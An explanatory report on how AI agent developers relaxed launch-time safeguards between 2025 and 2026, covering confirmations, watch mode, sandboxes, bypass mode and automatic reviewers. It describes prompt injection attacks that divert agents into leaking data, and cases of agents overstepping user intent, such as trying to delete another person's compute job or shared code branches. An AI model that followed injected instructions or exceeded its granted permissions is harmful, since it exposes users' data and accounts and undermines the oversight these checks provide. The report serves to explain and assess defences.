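# How launch-time restrictions on computer-use and coding agents were relaxed, 2025 to 2026

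## What the first agents had to ask for or refuse, and why

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing answers. A computer-use agent operates software through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Given a shopping list, it can open a supermarket's website, search for each item, fill the basket and go to the checkout. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine or server. Given a bug report, it can read the code, change a few files and run the project's tests to check the fix.

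Unlike a chatbot, an agent that misreads a shopping list may spend the user's money, so OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies launched their early agents with restrictions. The agents had to ask before certain actions, declined some lawful tasks, and worked on some websites only while the user was present. Over 2025 and 2026, the companies dropped some of these restrictions, kept others, and had software do some of the checking.

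### Operator's launch rules

OpenAI released Operator, a computer-use agent with its own web browser, as a research preview on 23 January 2025. At first, only Pro subscribers in the United States could use it. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how the underlying model receives a screenshot, reasons about the next step, clicks or types, and repeats this until it has finished or needs the user. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Operator* (2025), sets out four rules for when Operator had to involve the user or stop the task.

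When Operator reached a login page, a payment form or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors), it asked the user to take over the browser and complete it. OpenAI said that Operator neither collected nor took screenshots of what the user entered. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch post for Operator's successor, explains that the model doesn't need a password to do its work and that it is safer if the model never sees one. This protects the password more than the account, since the agent can act inside the account once the user has logged in.

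A confirmation is a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve an action. Operator would draft an email and then ask whether to send it, or select a folder of old notifications and ask before deleting them. OpenAI put the question at the last step so that the user could check the work before it became permanent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of OpenAI's instructions to the model, and Willison quoted from them in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The model was to ask before submitting purchases, deleting or editing data, making appointments or sending messages, but not before adding items to a cart, so an order of thirty groceries would produce only one question, at the end.

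Operator asked for confirmation because OpenAI had trained and instructed it to. Models can fail to follow their training, so Operator could sometimes fail to ask. OpenAI measured how often this happened before launching it.

OpenAI did not consider user confirmation enough for some lawful but risky tasks. It trained Operator to decline whole classes of them, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as judging a job application, and called this proactive refusal. Even with an honest user, the agent might get a bank transfer wrong. Other restrictions addressed misuse. Operator refused plainly harmful requests, such as buying illegal drugs, and could not open websites that OpenAI had blocked in advance, including many gambling sites and gun retailers.

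Watch mode applied to sensitive sites; OpenAI's examples were email and financial services. On these sites, Operator paused automatically when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. The rule kept the user present to catch mistakes, but someone who stayed active on the page while thinking about something else would still have satisfied it.

### Why OpenAI drew the lines there

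OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the agent, traces harm to three possible sources: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a hostile website that tries to mislead the agent. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic later divided the risks of its own agents in much the same way, into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers.

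The division matters because a safeguard that works against one source of harm can be useless against another. Asking the user to confirm an action helps when the model has picked the wrong recipient, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to commit fraud and will approve every step. OpenAI therefore relied on refusals, blocked sites and monitoring against misuse, and listed confirmations, proactive refusals and watch mode as its defences against the model's mistakes.

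Hostile websites expose the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a web page, file or message to divert the agent from the user's request. The attack can work because the agent reads the user's request and the page as parts of the same input, and may treat a sentence on the page as an order. OpenAI gave the example of hidden text on a page that tricks the agent into sending private data to the attacker. In a milder case from the system card, Operator is checking a mailbox for the user when it finds an email that appears to come from the user and contains a request to fill in a survey. Operator asks the user whether to go ahead.

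OpenAI trained Operator to ignore such instructions and added a separate monitoring model that paused the task when it detected something suspicious on the screen. The confirmation rules meant for honest mistakes also helped, because an attacker who had fooled the agent still needed it to send an email or complete a purchase, and a confirmation request at that point could give the user a chance to stop it. OpenAI called these rules "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems about right, since they work only if the agent asks and the user notices what is wrong.

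To decide which rule to apply, OpenAI split each user goal, or task, into the steps the model would take, which it called actions. It then sorted tasks and actions by how severe the harm to the user or others could be, and by how easily someone could reverse it. In its example, the agent searches for shoes, goes to the retailer's checkout and completes the purchase. Buying the wrong pair would inconvenience and frustrate the user, which OpenAI considered bad enough to require a safeguard at the purchase but not to forbid the task.

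OpenAI barred Operator from buying or selling stocks at all, even though on the screen the task looks like buying shoes, with a form to fill in and a button to press. OpenAI said only that the risk in such cases was too significant. The different treatment suggests a fuller explanation, which is that a bad trade is harder to undo. A shop will often take shoes back, whereas an investor who has sold the wrong shares may have to buy them back at a higher price.

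Sorting actions by type can miss serious mistakes, as OpenAI's own trials showed. Among the mistakes the model made without safeguards, OpenAI counted a medication reminder set for the wrong date as possibly severe. Calendar entries are usually harmless and easy to correct, so a rule based on the type of action would have treated this reminder like one to buy milk, even though it could have hurt someone before anybody saw the error.

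OpenAI described some of the limits as temporary from the start. It introduced the proactive refusals in the system card with "In this early stage", and the research post published the same day used "For now" about the same tasks. OpenAI also said it had tuned Operator's refusals of harmful requests to be especially cautious for the initial release. It used no such wording for confirmations or, at first, for watch mode. Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) kept the watch mode rule for the new product and added, "We may revisit this in the future".

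Neither the launch post nor the system card for Operator gave a date or a test result at which the refusals would end. OpenAI said in general terms that it would learn from real use and adjust. In January 2025 it had justified the refusals by how severe and how reversible a mistake would be. A mistaken bank transfer is no easier to reverse when the model improves, so by that reasoning, a good case for ending the refusals would have to show that the agent made fewer serious mistakes, or that some other safeguard now caught them.

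### Prompts, rules and boundaries for coding agents

Coding agents began with simpler rules. At launch, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's reason was that most users were programmers, who could read a command and judge what it would do.

A permission prompt is the request the user sees. Anthropic's documentation shows one for running a project's test suite. It displays the exact command and gives the user options including approving it once, approving it and not being asked again about commands of that kind, or refusing. If the user chooses not to be asked again, the program saves an allow rule, a setting that lets a named kind of command run without a prompt.

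A rule that allows one test command permits little else, but a rule that allows every command starting with "python" permits almost anything, because Python can run whatever program the agent writes. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of documentation for its coding agent Codex, warns against such broad rules.

Unlike Operator's confirmations, Claude Code's permission prompts are enforced by the surrounding program, which checks each action against the rules, so the model cannot skip a required prompt. The weak point is the person answering. A coding agent may run a great many commands in an afternoon, nearly all of them harmless, and people pay less attention after many routine approvals. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* calls this approval fatigue.

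A sandbox reduces how often an agent has to ask for permission by limiting what can go wrong. The operating system restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Slides from UT Austin on agent permissions treat what the agent can access and when it must ask as separate design questions, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* does the same for Codex. An agent confined to the project folder, with its network access off, can edit files and run tests there without asking, but it has to ask before downloading a library from the internet.

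The boundary also holds when the agent has been fooled. Suppose a file in the project contains hidden instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger's server. With no network access, the command fails even if the model follows the instructions. The agent can still damage files inside the sandbox.

### Six changes that go by the name of relaxation

People use "relaxing the restrictions" for at least six different changes. They can happen separately, and they call for different evidence.

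- Ending a refusal opens a class of tasks that the agent used to decline. If a developer lets its agent make bank transfers, it may still require a confirmation before the money moves. The evidence to look for is how often the agent gets such tasks wrong, and how costly the errors are.
- Asking less often leaves the permitted tasks as they were and removes some of the pauses. A developer can do this by narrowing the list of actions that need a confirmation, and a user can do it with an allow rule. Fewer questions need not mean less protection if a sandbox has made the missing ones unnecessary.
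- Ending required supervision lets the agent continue on a sensitive site after the user has walked away. It could still stop for a confirmation before sending an email. Nobody would be watching the steps in between.
- Offering an opt-in bypass gives users a mode that switches off most or all permission prompts. Anthropic recommends its version only for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage, and OpenAI's bypass for Codex removes the sandbox along with the prompts. Users who never select such a mode keep their protections, so its effect depends on how many people turn it on and where they use it.
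- Replacing the human reviewer with a model keeps the check and changes who performs it. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a request to cross the sandbox boundary goes to a separate reviewing agent, which approves or denies it. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The useful comparison is between the automatic reviewer's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and the miss rate of the people it replaces.
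- Changing the default alters what happens to users who choose nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces one such change, under which new sessions on several subscription plans start with an automatic reviewer. The option already existed. Moving it from a setting that people sought out to the one they begin with affects a much larger and probably less expert group.

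One announcement can contain several of these changes. For example, a company that turns on an automatic reviewer for everyone both replaces the human reviewer and changes the default. A test showing that the automatic reviewer performs well for experienced volunteers would justify only part of that decision.

An agent can also become riskier without any of its restrictions being relaxed. When OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it kept confirmations, watch mode and the refusal of bank transfers. But the new agent could also run code in a terminal and use data from connected services such as Gmail, and OpenAI offered it to subscribers on cheaper plans. OpenAI acknowledged that these additions made the overall risk higher than Operator's, even with strengthened safeguards. It explained in the system card that a successful prompt injection could do more harm because the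 agent had more tools available at the same time. If an agent can read a mailbox and submit web forms, for example, an attacker could use it to steal private emails and send them out through a form.

More mistakes also get through as the number of users grows. If people give the agent ten times as many tasks and confirmations catch the same share of mistakes, roughly ten times as many mistakes get through. Anthropic distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage one failure could do. It says that progress on safeguards and training has steadily made failures less likely, while wider access keeps increasing the possible damage.

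## How the rules for browser and computer-use agents changed

OpenAI kept Operator's rules the same in its first major update, on 23 May 2025, when it replaced the original model, a version of GPT-4o, with one based on o3, which reasons at length before it acts. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) said that the new version had the same layers of protection as the old one. OpenAI had also given the model extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. The new model could write code, but Operator had no terminal to run it in. Outside developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) stayed on the GPT-4o version.

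### The merger into ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator with deep research, a tool that reads many sources and writes a long report. The resulting product, ChatGPT agent, kept Operator's main restrictions.

According to OpenAI's system card, watch mode came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. If the agent looked up a receipt in the user's webmail and then compared prices on public shopping sites, the user had to stay for the price comparison too. This made sense because an attacker could have used a shopping page to try to extract the mailbox's contents from the agent.

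OpenAI gave two different reasons for refusing account transfers. The launch post listed the refusal among protections against the model's mistakes, while the system card, published the same day, listed transfers among harmful or disallowed tasks, along with gambling and buying regulated goods. The difference may only be loose drafting, but it affects what would justify ending the refusal. A lower error rate would be a reason to allow transfers if OpenAI refused them because the agent might get them wrong, but it wouldn't be enough if OpenAI thought an agent shouldn't make them at all.

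OpenAI first offered ChatGPT agent to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, with 400 messages a month on Pro and 40 on the other plans. It soon added Enterprise and education customers, on 8 August, according to the product's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI let the terminal send only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page or a file, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government ones. A GET request can still leak data, because a program can write a password into the address it requests. This is probably why OpenAI also restricted what the terminal could fetch. The agent could get information from connected apps such as Gmail, but to act on those sites it needed the user to log in through the browser. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, its store of details from earlier conversations, so that a prompt injection couldn't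 steal them.

OpenAI said it might revisit watch mode, the terminal limits and the lack of memory. For watch mode, it said it would consider its progress on other safeguards and what it learned from real use. It did not say it might revisit confirmations or the refusal of transfers, although it said in the launch post that it would keep adjusting how much user oversight the agent needed.

From the first day, users could also schedule a finished task to repeat. OpenAI's example was a metrics report every Monday morning. The agent could prepare the report while the user slept if it needed only public websites. But the rules for scheduling and watch mode together imply that if the agent had to open the user's webmail in the visual browser, it would have paused until the user returned. OpenAI didn't discuss this conflict.

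However, watch mode applied only to the visual browser, so a repeating task that read the same mailbox through the Gmail connection would not have triggered it. This gap mattered less in 2025, when the agent could only read through these connections. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI let ChatGPT change content in Notion, Dropbox and other apps in March 2026. By June, ChatGPT could send an email through Gmail or Outlook once the user had seen the draft and chosen to send it.

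### Confirmation rules that developers can change

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI changed where the confirmation rules come from. Earlier models had learned a single confirmation policy in training. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow policies written in the instructions that accompany a task. OpenAI writes a platform policy for high-risk actions, and developers can add a confirmation policy for their own products. If the two conflict, OpenAI's instructions take precedence under what it calls the instruction hierarchy.

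Starting in March, developers could write their own policy and expect the model to follow it. This change was smaller than it sounds, since Operator had also received written instructions about when to ask.

OpenAI gave three reasons. It could correct problems in the policy quickly, without training a new model. Developers could fit the confirmations to their products. Users might one day adjust the policy too, for example to make it stricter in some areas, but OpenAI did not offer this at launch.

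The arrangement also has drawbacks that OpenAI did not discuss. If OpenAI can change the policy without releasing a model, it can also change it without publishing a system card, so outsiders can no longer rely on the card to learn which rules are in force. A written policy, like Operator's rules, also still works only if the model prompts the user.

OpenAI's guide *Computer use* includes a suggested policy for developers that sorts an agent's actions into three levels. The user has to take over for a few actions. The agent always asks immediately before taking certain others. It can take the rest without asking if the user's original request clearly allowed them, and otherwise it asks.

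Suppose a developer has adopted OpenAI's suggested policy, and an office manager tells the developer's agent to log in to a supplier's website, reorder printer toner and have it delivered to the office, and gives the address. The agent logs in without asking, because the manager asked it to. It also fills in the delivery form without asking. The policy treats contact details as sensitive data and typing them into a form as sending them to someone else, but the manager has already approved this use of the address. The agent asks for confirmation only once, before placing the order, because financial transactions always need it.

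Now suppose the manager writes only "reorder the toner", and the agent finds the address in an old invoice. Nobody has approved sending the address to this supplier, so the agent asks before typing it and again before placing the order. The model and policy are the same, but the agent asks an extra question because the request didn't include the address.

Another developer, building a purchasing tool for a hospital, might write a stricter policy that makes the agent ask before logging in, before accepting a substitute product, and before paying. It isn't clear whether OpenAI would let a third developer skip confirmation for orders under $100. Its guide recommends a confirmation for every financial transaction, but offers the wording for developers to adapt. The platform policy would override the developer's if it covered small purchases, but OpenAI did not list in the system card which actions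 count as high-risk.

The guide also moved some steps from the user to the agent. Operator had made the user take over at login pages and CAPTCHAs. Under OpenAI's suggested policy, an agent can log in if the user's request allowed it, and can solve a CAPTCHA after the user confirms. The user still takes over for the final step of changing a password, and for getting past a browser's security warning or a website's paywall.

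The policy makes agents ask for permission later and less often. OpenAI tells developers that the agent should do as much safe work as it can before asking, and should combine several imminent, well-defined actions into one question. It also warns them not to include steps that are still unclear. For example, an agent could reasonably ask once about sending the same file to three named colleagues. If it asked at the start for permission to "handle the invoices", the user would be approving actions that neither the user nor the agent could yet describe.

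OpenAI kept user confirmations for computer use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has a section on them, as does the GPT-5.6 card from July.

### The end of required supervision

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, on 9 July 2026. The same day it announced that it would discontinue Atlas, its separate web browser with a built-in agent. By September it had withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and was directing that agent's users to ChatGPT Work and to a new tool called cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer.

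The cloud browser began with tighter limits than ChatGPT agent had. In July, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it worked only on public pages and stopped at requests for a login or payment. OpenAI lifted both limits within two months, and a later version of that document describes the new rules.

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Cloud browser, July 2026 | Cloud browser, autumn 2026 |
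|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | User takes over the browser | Task stops | User fills in a secure form |
| Paying | Agent asks first | Task stops | Agent asks first |
| User leaves | Task pauses in sensitive contexts | Task continues | Task continues |
| Access to websites | Any site that OpenAI has not blocked | Supported public sites | Agent asks before each new site, unless the user changes the setting |

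The agent's ability to work alone mattered little in July because it had no access to the user's accounts. On 25 August, OpenAI opened the cloud browser to websites that require a login and told Plus and Pro subscribers that they could "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". Notebookcheck, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI's documentation had ruled out logins shortly before.

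OpenAI has not announced that it ended watch mode. In September it still described the rule on its *ChatGPT agent* help page, below a notice that the product was no longer available. It says a cloud browser task will pause when the agent needs information, a login or a confirmation, but does not list the user's absence as a reason. Watch mode probably disappeared along with ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI probably chose not to bring it back in the replacement. OpenAI did not say in the release notes whether it had weighed the two considerations it named in 2025.

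OpenAI's original examples of sensitive sites were email and banking. Its examples for the cloud browser include utility accounts, appointment bookings, accounting software and an insurance portal where a user might check the cost of an X-ray. The agent may still behave differently on a bank's website, but medical costs and company accounts are sensitive too, and OpenAI presents work involving them as something users can leave running.

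Several new checks serve part of watch mode's intended purpose. By default, the agent asks before it visits a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT review each new address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Before the agent shows a login form, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions. If the monitor finds one, it may pause or stop the conversation so the user can decide what to do.

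These checks may catch things that a tired or bored user would miss, such as a fake login page. But most of them run at particular moments, such as opening a website or logging in, and many mistakes happen in between. For example, an agent matching invoices in accounting software might enter a payment against the wrong customer. Because the user can correct the record later, the agent may never have to ask before making the change. A user who was watching might have noticed the error. The new monitoring might also catch it, but OpenAI gave no figures in the release notes for how well the monitoring works.

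Users can still supervise agents. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a second browser in which users can follow the agent's work and annotate the page. Watching is now optional, whereas ChatGPT agent required it in sensitive accounts.

OpenAI made a similar change for agents that control the user's own computer. In May 2026, it let Codex, its coding agent, keep operating a Mac after the screen had locked. A week earlier, it had let users follow Codex and approve its actions from a phone. A developer can now leave the office while the agent tests an app on the desktop, then approve the next step from the train. The user still confirms the agent's actions, but may be distracted and working from a small screen.

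### Tasks that start without the user

Scheduled tasks could do much more once the agent no longer needed someone present. In June 2026, OpenAI rebuilt them to monitor websites and connected apps as often as once an hour. It said unattended tasks might pause after a period of inactivity, a much looser rule than watch mode, which stopped the agent in the middle of a task. When it launched ChatGPT Work, OpenAI said scheduled tasks could use both connected apps and the browser.

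On 25 August, the day it opened the cloud browser to logged-in websites, OpenAI also let outside events start a task. Users can ask ChatGPT Work to respond when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or a proposed code change is updated on GitHub. If an action needs approval, the task waits until the user reviews it.

This makes prompt injection easier to attempt. If a user has ChatGPT respond to new email, anyone who knows the address can start the task and supply the text the agent reads. The attacker still has to get past the model's training and, for a consequential action, the user's confirmation. But the user may be asleep when the message arrives, and the next morning may see only the request for approval.

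OpenAI went further on 29 September with "dots", agents that work continuously on a goal and have their own cloud computer. The user connects the apps the dot needs and decides what it may do on its own. OpenAI first offered dots to adult subscribers on its more expensive plans, excluding Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and kept them off by default for Enterprise customers.

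OpenAI has also brought memory back to its agents. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue hosted by MIT, notes that OpenAI disabled memory at launch, but also lists chat history and stored memories among the things ChatGPT agent can use. That list may describe ChatGPT in general. The evidence is clearer for OpenAI's later products. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* told users that their ChatGPT memory was built into the browser. When OpenAI let users text their dots in October 2026, it said that a dot keeps the same memory in the app and by text.

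OpenAI had disabled memory because an attacker might use an agent to steal it. That could still happen, and a dot has access to more of the user's apps than ChatGPT agent did at launch. In June 2026, OpenAI offered every logged-in user an optional Lockdown Mode that makes it harder for an attacker to get data out, but it does this mostly by turning off agent mode, live browsing and several other features.

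The record is less clear on the terminal limits. OpenAI's release notes from March to October 2026 contain no announcement that it lifted the download-only rule or applied it to ChatGPT Work. The original limit no longer has any effect because ChatGPT agent is no longer available.

In June 2026, OpenAI also began letting users choose whether ChatGPT asks every time it uses a connected app, before any change, or only before important changes. In September, it applied this general setting to new connections of health data. For users who had never changed the setting, ChatGPT could now use their health records when relevant without asking each time, though it would still ask before a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI justified this by saying that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen not to be asked each time. That is good evidence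 that most people found the questions unnecessary, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT used the data in a way that someone would have objected to. The new default also applies to people who would have preferred to be asked.

### Whether the agent will make a bank transfer

ChatGPT agent refused to make bank transfers, but OpenAI's published rules no longer make clear whether they are allowed. On its current help page for the cloud browser, OpenAI says that the agent will ask before making a payment and that ChatGPT may restrict some actions, without mentioning bank transfers.

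OpenAI's guide for developers does not show that the company dropped its rule that the agent must refuse account transfers. The guide lists "confirming financial transactions" among the actions that need a confirmation, and a transfer is a financial transaction in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI already had both rules in July 2025, when the ChatGPT agent card reported tests of whether the agent asked before completing financial transactions and whether it refused account transfers.

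In May 2026, however, OpenAI launched a personal finance feature that reads a user's bank and investment accounts, and said that ChatGPT could not move money, pay bills or place trades. OpenAI was describing a feature that receives account data through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. We can't infer from this what the cloud browser would do if a user logged in to the bank's own website and asked it to pay the rent.

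The rules on paying bills depend on the product. The finance feature can't pay an electricity bill, but the cloud browser can log in to the electricity company's website. Paying the bill there would presumably need a confirmation, like any other payment.

As of November 2026, OpenAI allows payments after a confirmation but does not document how the agent handles bank transfers. The refusal to make them may still be in force, either in the model's training or in the platform policy, or it may have ended without an announcement. A user could test this by trying a transfer, but the result might not hold for long because OpenAI can rewrite the policy quickly.

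One recent change strengthened the check on ordinary purchases. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for dots, according to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes. Before a dot pays, the user sees the shop, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The dot and the shop receive a substitute for the card number.

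A payment through Wallet requires the user's face or fingerprint, which the model cannot supply, so a dot that fails to ask first shouldn't be able to complete the purchase. In this respect, Wallet is closer to a coding agent's permission prompts than to Operator's confirmations. The check applies only to payments made through Wallet, and users can still approve one without reading the screen. OpenAI first offered Wallet to adult Pro subscribers in the United States.

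### Anthropic's and Google's browser agents

In August 2025, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model operate the user's own browser. It blocked the extension from financial services websites, adult sites and sites offering pirated content. OpenAI was less restrictive about banking. It let ChatGPT agent work inside a bank account while the user watched, and refused only certain tasks there. Anthropic's block didn't depend on the model recognising a transfer, but it also prevented harmless tasks such as checking a balance.

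On other websites, Anthropic's rules resembled OpenAI's. Users decided which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. In an experimental autonomous mode, Claude asked less often, but Anthropic kept some protections for highly sensitive actions. Anthropic offered this mode in its first public test, with about 1,000 subscribers, and did not require users to stay at the screen. OpenAI still required watch mode at the time.

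Google loosened supervision earlier than either of the other two companies. When it presented its experimental browser agent, Project Mariner, in December 2024, the agent could act only in the tab the user had open and asked for final confirmation before a purchase. In May 2025, Google moved Mariner to computers in the cloud, where it could work on up to ten tasks at once while the user did something else. Users couldn't watch that many tasks closely, so they now controlled the agent mainly by answering its questions and checking its results.

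In December 2025, Google said the agent in its Chrome browser could visit banking sites if the user approved. Chrome checks each address against a list of sensitive sites, which also covers those with medical information, and asks the user before the agent opens one. Because the list is fixed, this check doesn't rely on the model's judgement. The agent also needs permission to log in with a saved password, and it is supposed to stop before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, so that the user can approve the step or finish it themselves. Google added a second model that reviews each planned action and rejects it if it doesn't serve the user's request. That model sees only a description of the action and none of the web page's content, so that instructions hidden on the page can't mislead it too.

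## How permission rules for coding agents changed

At launch, Claude Code asked for permission before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer, such as one to copy a file or start a program). Anthropic described this default as deliberately cautious in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A developer who started a long task and stepped away might return to find the agent still waiting for permission to run its second command.

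Over the next year and a half, Anthropic reduced the number of questions, at first by letting users answer some of them in advance.

### Allow rules and other early shortcuts

Anthropic began to loosen Claude Code's permission rules before the tool was generally available. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 0.2.47 let developers press Shift+Tab to accept all file edits without a prompt. Version 0.2.67 let a team save its permission rules in the project's folder, so one person's decision to allow a command could apply to everyone working on the code.

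In the mode that accepts edits, the agent can now also create, move and delete files inside the project without asking, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

Anthropic also keeps a list of commands it considers harmless enough to run without a prompt. In two releases shortly before auto mode arrived, it added seventeen commands, including ones that compare two files or list running programs. Adding a command to this list removes a prompt for every user, whereas an allow rule affects only the people or projects that have saved it.

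Since version 1.0.72, developers have also been able to write rules that make Claude Code always ask before it uses a particular tool. A deny rule forbids an action outright. A team might let the agent run tests freely, require it to ask before publishing code, and forbid it from running the company's deployment command.

Permission rules work only if the program matches them to commands correctly. In early 2026, Anthropic fixed two bugs in Claude Code. One let a user's allow rule override a company's requirement that Claude Code ask for permission. The other made Claude Code suggest broader allow rules than a command needed, so some people who chose not to be asked again had probably given more permission than they intended.

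A sandbox also reduces the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the limits on file and network access apply to both a command and any program it starts. If the agent tries to reach something outside the sandbox, Claude Code notifies the user, who can allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access to the network or the rest of the machine.

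### Bypass mode

Developers could turn off Claude Code's permission prompts by starting it with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns on bypass mode. The changelog has no entry for when the flag was introduced. The flag first appears under version 1.0.7, in which Anthropic fixed a bug that sometimes stopped it from working in non-interactive runs. That release came soon after Claude Code became generally available in May 2025, so the flag existed by about then.

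In a talk in late 2025, Willison said that Claude Code in bypass mode felt like a completely different product, though he also explained why people should never use that mode. The default mode required constant attention, while bypass mode let him leave the agent to work on a hard problem and do something else.

In bypass mode, Claude Code doesn't ask for permission before running commands or changing files, even files it otherwise protects. One of these is `.bashrc`, which holds commands that run when the user opens a terminal, so an agent that edits it can affect the computer long after the session ends. Around the end of April 2026, Anthropic also removed the permission prompts for changes to `.claude/`, a folder that holds Claude Code's settings.

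Some restrictions remain:

- Deny rules still apply, so a company can forbid particular commands even in bypass mode.
- Claude Code recognises many commands that would delete the user's home folder or the whole disk, and either asks the user or refuses.
- The user has to enable the mode when starting the session and, the first time, accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks.
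- Company administrators can block the mode altogether.

By November 2026, users could turn off even the prompt for dangerous deletions, with a setting called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic tells them to do this only in an isolated environment that contains nothing they need to keep.

Anthropic recommends running bypass mode in an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and preferably no internet access. In 2025, it offered developers a ready-made container with a firewall and said they could run the agent unattended in it with the bypass flag on. It also warned that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Claude Code credentials. The container protects the rest of the computer, but the agent needs some code and credentials inside it to work.

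### How auto mode handles a command

Anthropic built auto mode as a safer replacement for bypass mode. It removes most permission prompts, but an automatic reviewer checks many of the agent's actions before they run and can block them.

The reviewer is mainly meant to catch cases where an agent may go further than the user wanted or misunderstand what an action will affect. Anthropic describes a case from its own staff in which a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared group of computers and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

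Suppose a developer using auto mode asks the agent to fix a bug and then clean up old branches. A branch is a separate line of work on the code, and teams usually keep branches on a shared server as well as on their own computers. To fix the bug, the agent searches the project and reads several files, which Claude Code allows without review because reading changes nothing. The agent then edits two files in the project, also without review, because the developer can inspect and undo the edits later with version control, the software that records changes to the code.

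Next, the agent writes a command to delete every branch on the server whose name matches a pattern. Claude Code first checks the developer's own rules. A deny rule that covered the command would stop it, and a narrow allow rule would let it run. But in auto mode, Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the review.

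No rule covers this command, so it goes to the automatic reviewer, which compares it with what the developer asked for. The developer didn't say which branches to delete and may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Deleting the shared ones could destroy a colleague's work, so the reviewer blocks the command.

Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and tells it to find a safer way instead of getting around the refusal. The agent might delete only the local branches, or ask the developer which ones to remove. If the developer then names two branches on the server, the reviewer can accept that as approval to delete those two. A vaguer answer may not be enough. In Anthropic's example, "you can force-push" doesn't unblock a forced push (one that overwrites the shared history of the code) because it doesn't name the branch.

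If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total during a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. In runs with no user to ask, Claude Code originally ended the session when it reached either limit. By November 2026, it refused the action and let the agent continue with the task.

The main modes now differ as follows.

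| Mode in Claude Code | Actions that run without a question | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | The user decides |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and simple file commands inside the project | The user decides |
| Don't ask | The same as Manual | Claude Code refuses |
| Auto | Reading files, edits inside the project | The automatic reviewer decides |
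| Bypass | Almost everything | Claude Code asks or refuses |

A user's allow rules can add to the second column in every mode except bypass, where they have no effect. The "don't ask" mode also stops permission prompts, by automatically denying any action that would otherwise trigger one. It suits an automated job whose owner knows in advance which commands it will need.

The reviewer works in two steps to save time and money. It first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. It reasons through the decision only if the first step flags the action, and this second step clears many of the false alarms. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. A separate check scans incoming web pages and other material for prompt injection,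 and warns the agent if it finds something suspicious.

By default, the reviewer trusts the project folder and the servers already linked to it, and treats everything else as external. An administrator can add the company's own services to the trusted list. A user's approval can clear many blocks, but not all. For example, Anthropic says that users who want to send secrets to an external address have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

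Since launch, Anthropic has made the reviewer's default rules stricter in some ways and looser in others. It first described more than twenty kinds of action to block. By November, the list in its documentation had over forty entries, including commands that turn off security tests and commands that start another agent in bypass mode. In March, auto mode also blocked the agent from pushing code directly to the main branch, the version from which a team usually builds its product. Anthropic now allows this by default, as long as the code breaks no other rule, such as the one against exposing secrets.

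Besides affecting permission prompts, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic. In the branches example, a more cautious agent might have asked which branches the developer meant before any command reached the reviewer.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode, which let Claude Code work with fewer permission prompts, on 24 March 2026 as an opt-in research preview for Team subscribers. A week later, in another research preview, Anthropic let Claude Code open and click through desktop applications from the terminal. Anthropic made auto mode generally available on 10 July.

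On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and those with a pinned default saw no change. Anyone could return to manual approval with a keystroke. Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for the reviewer.

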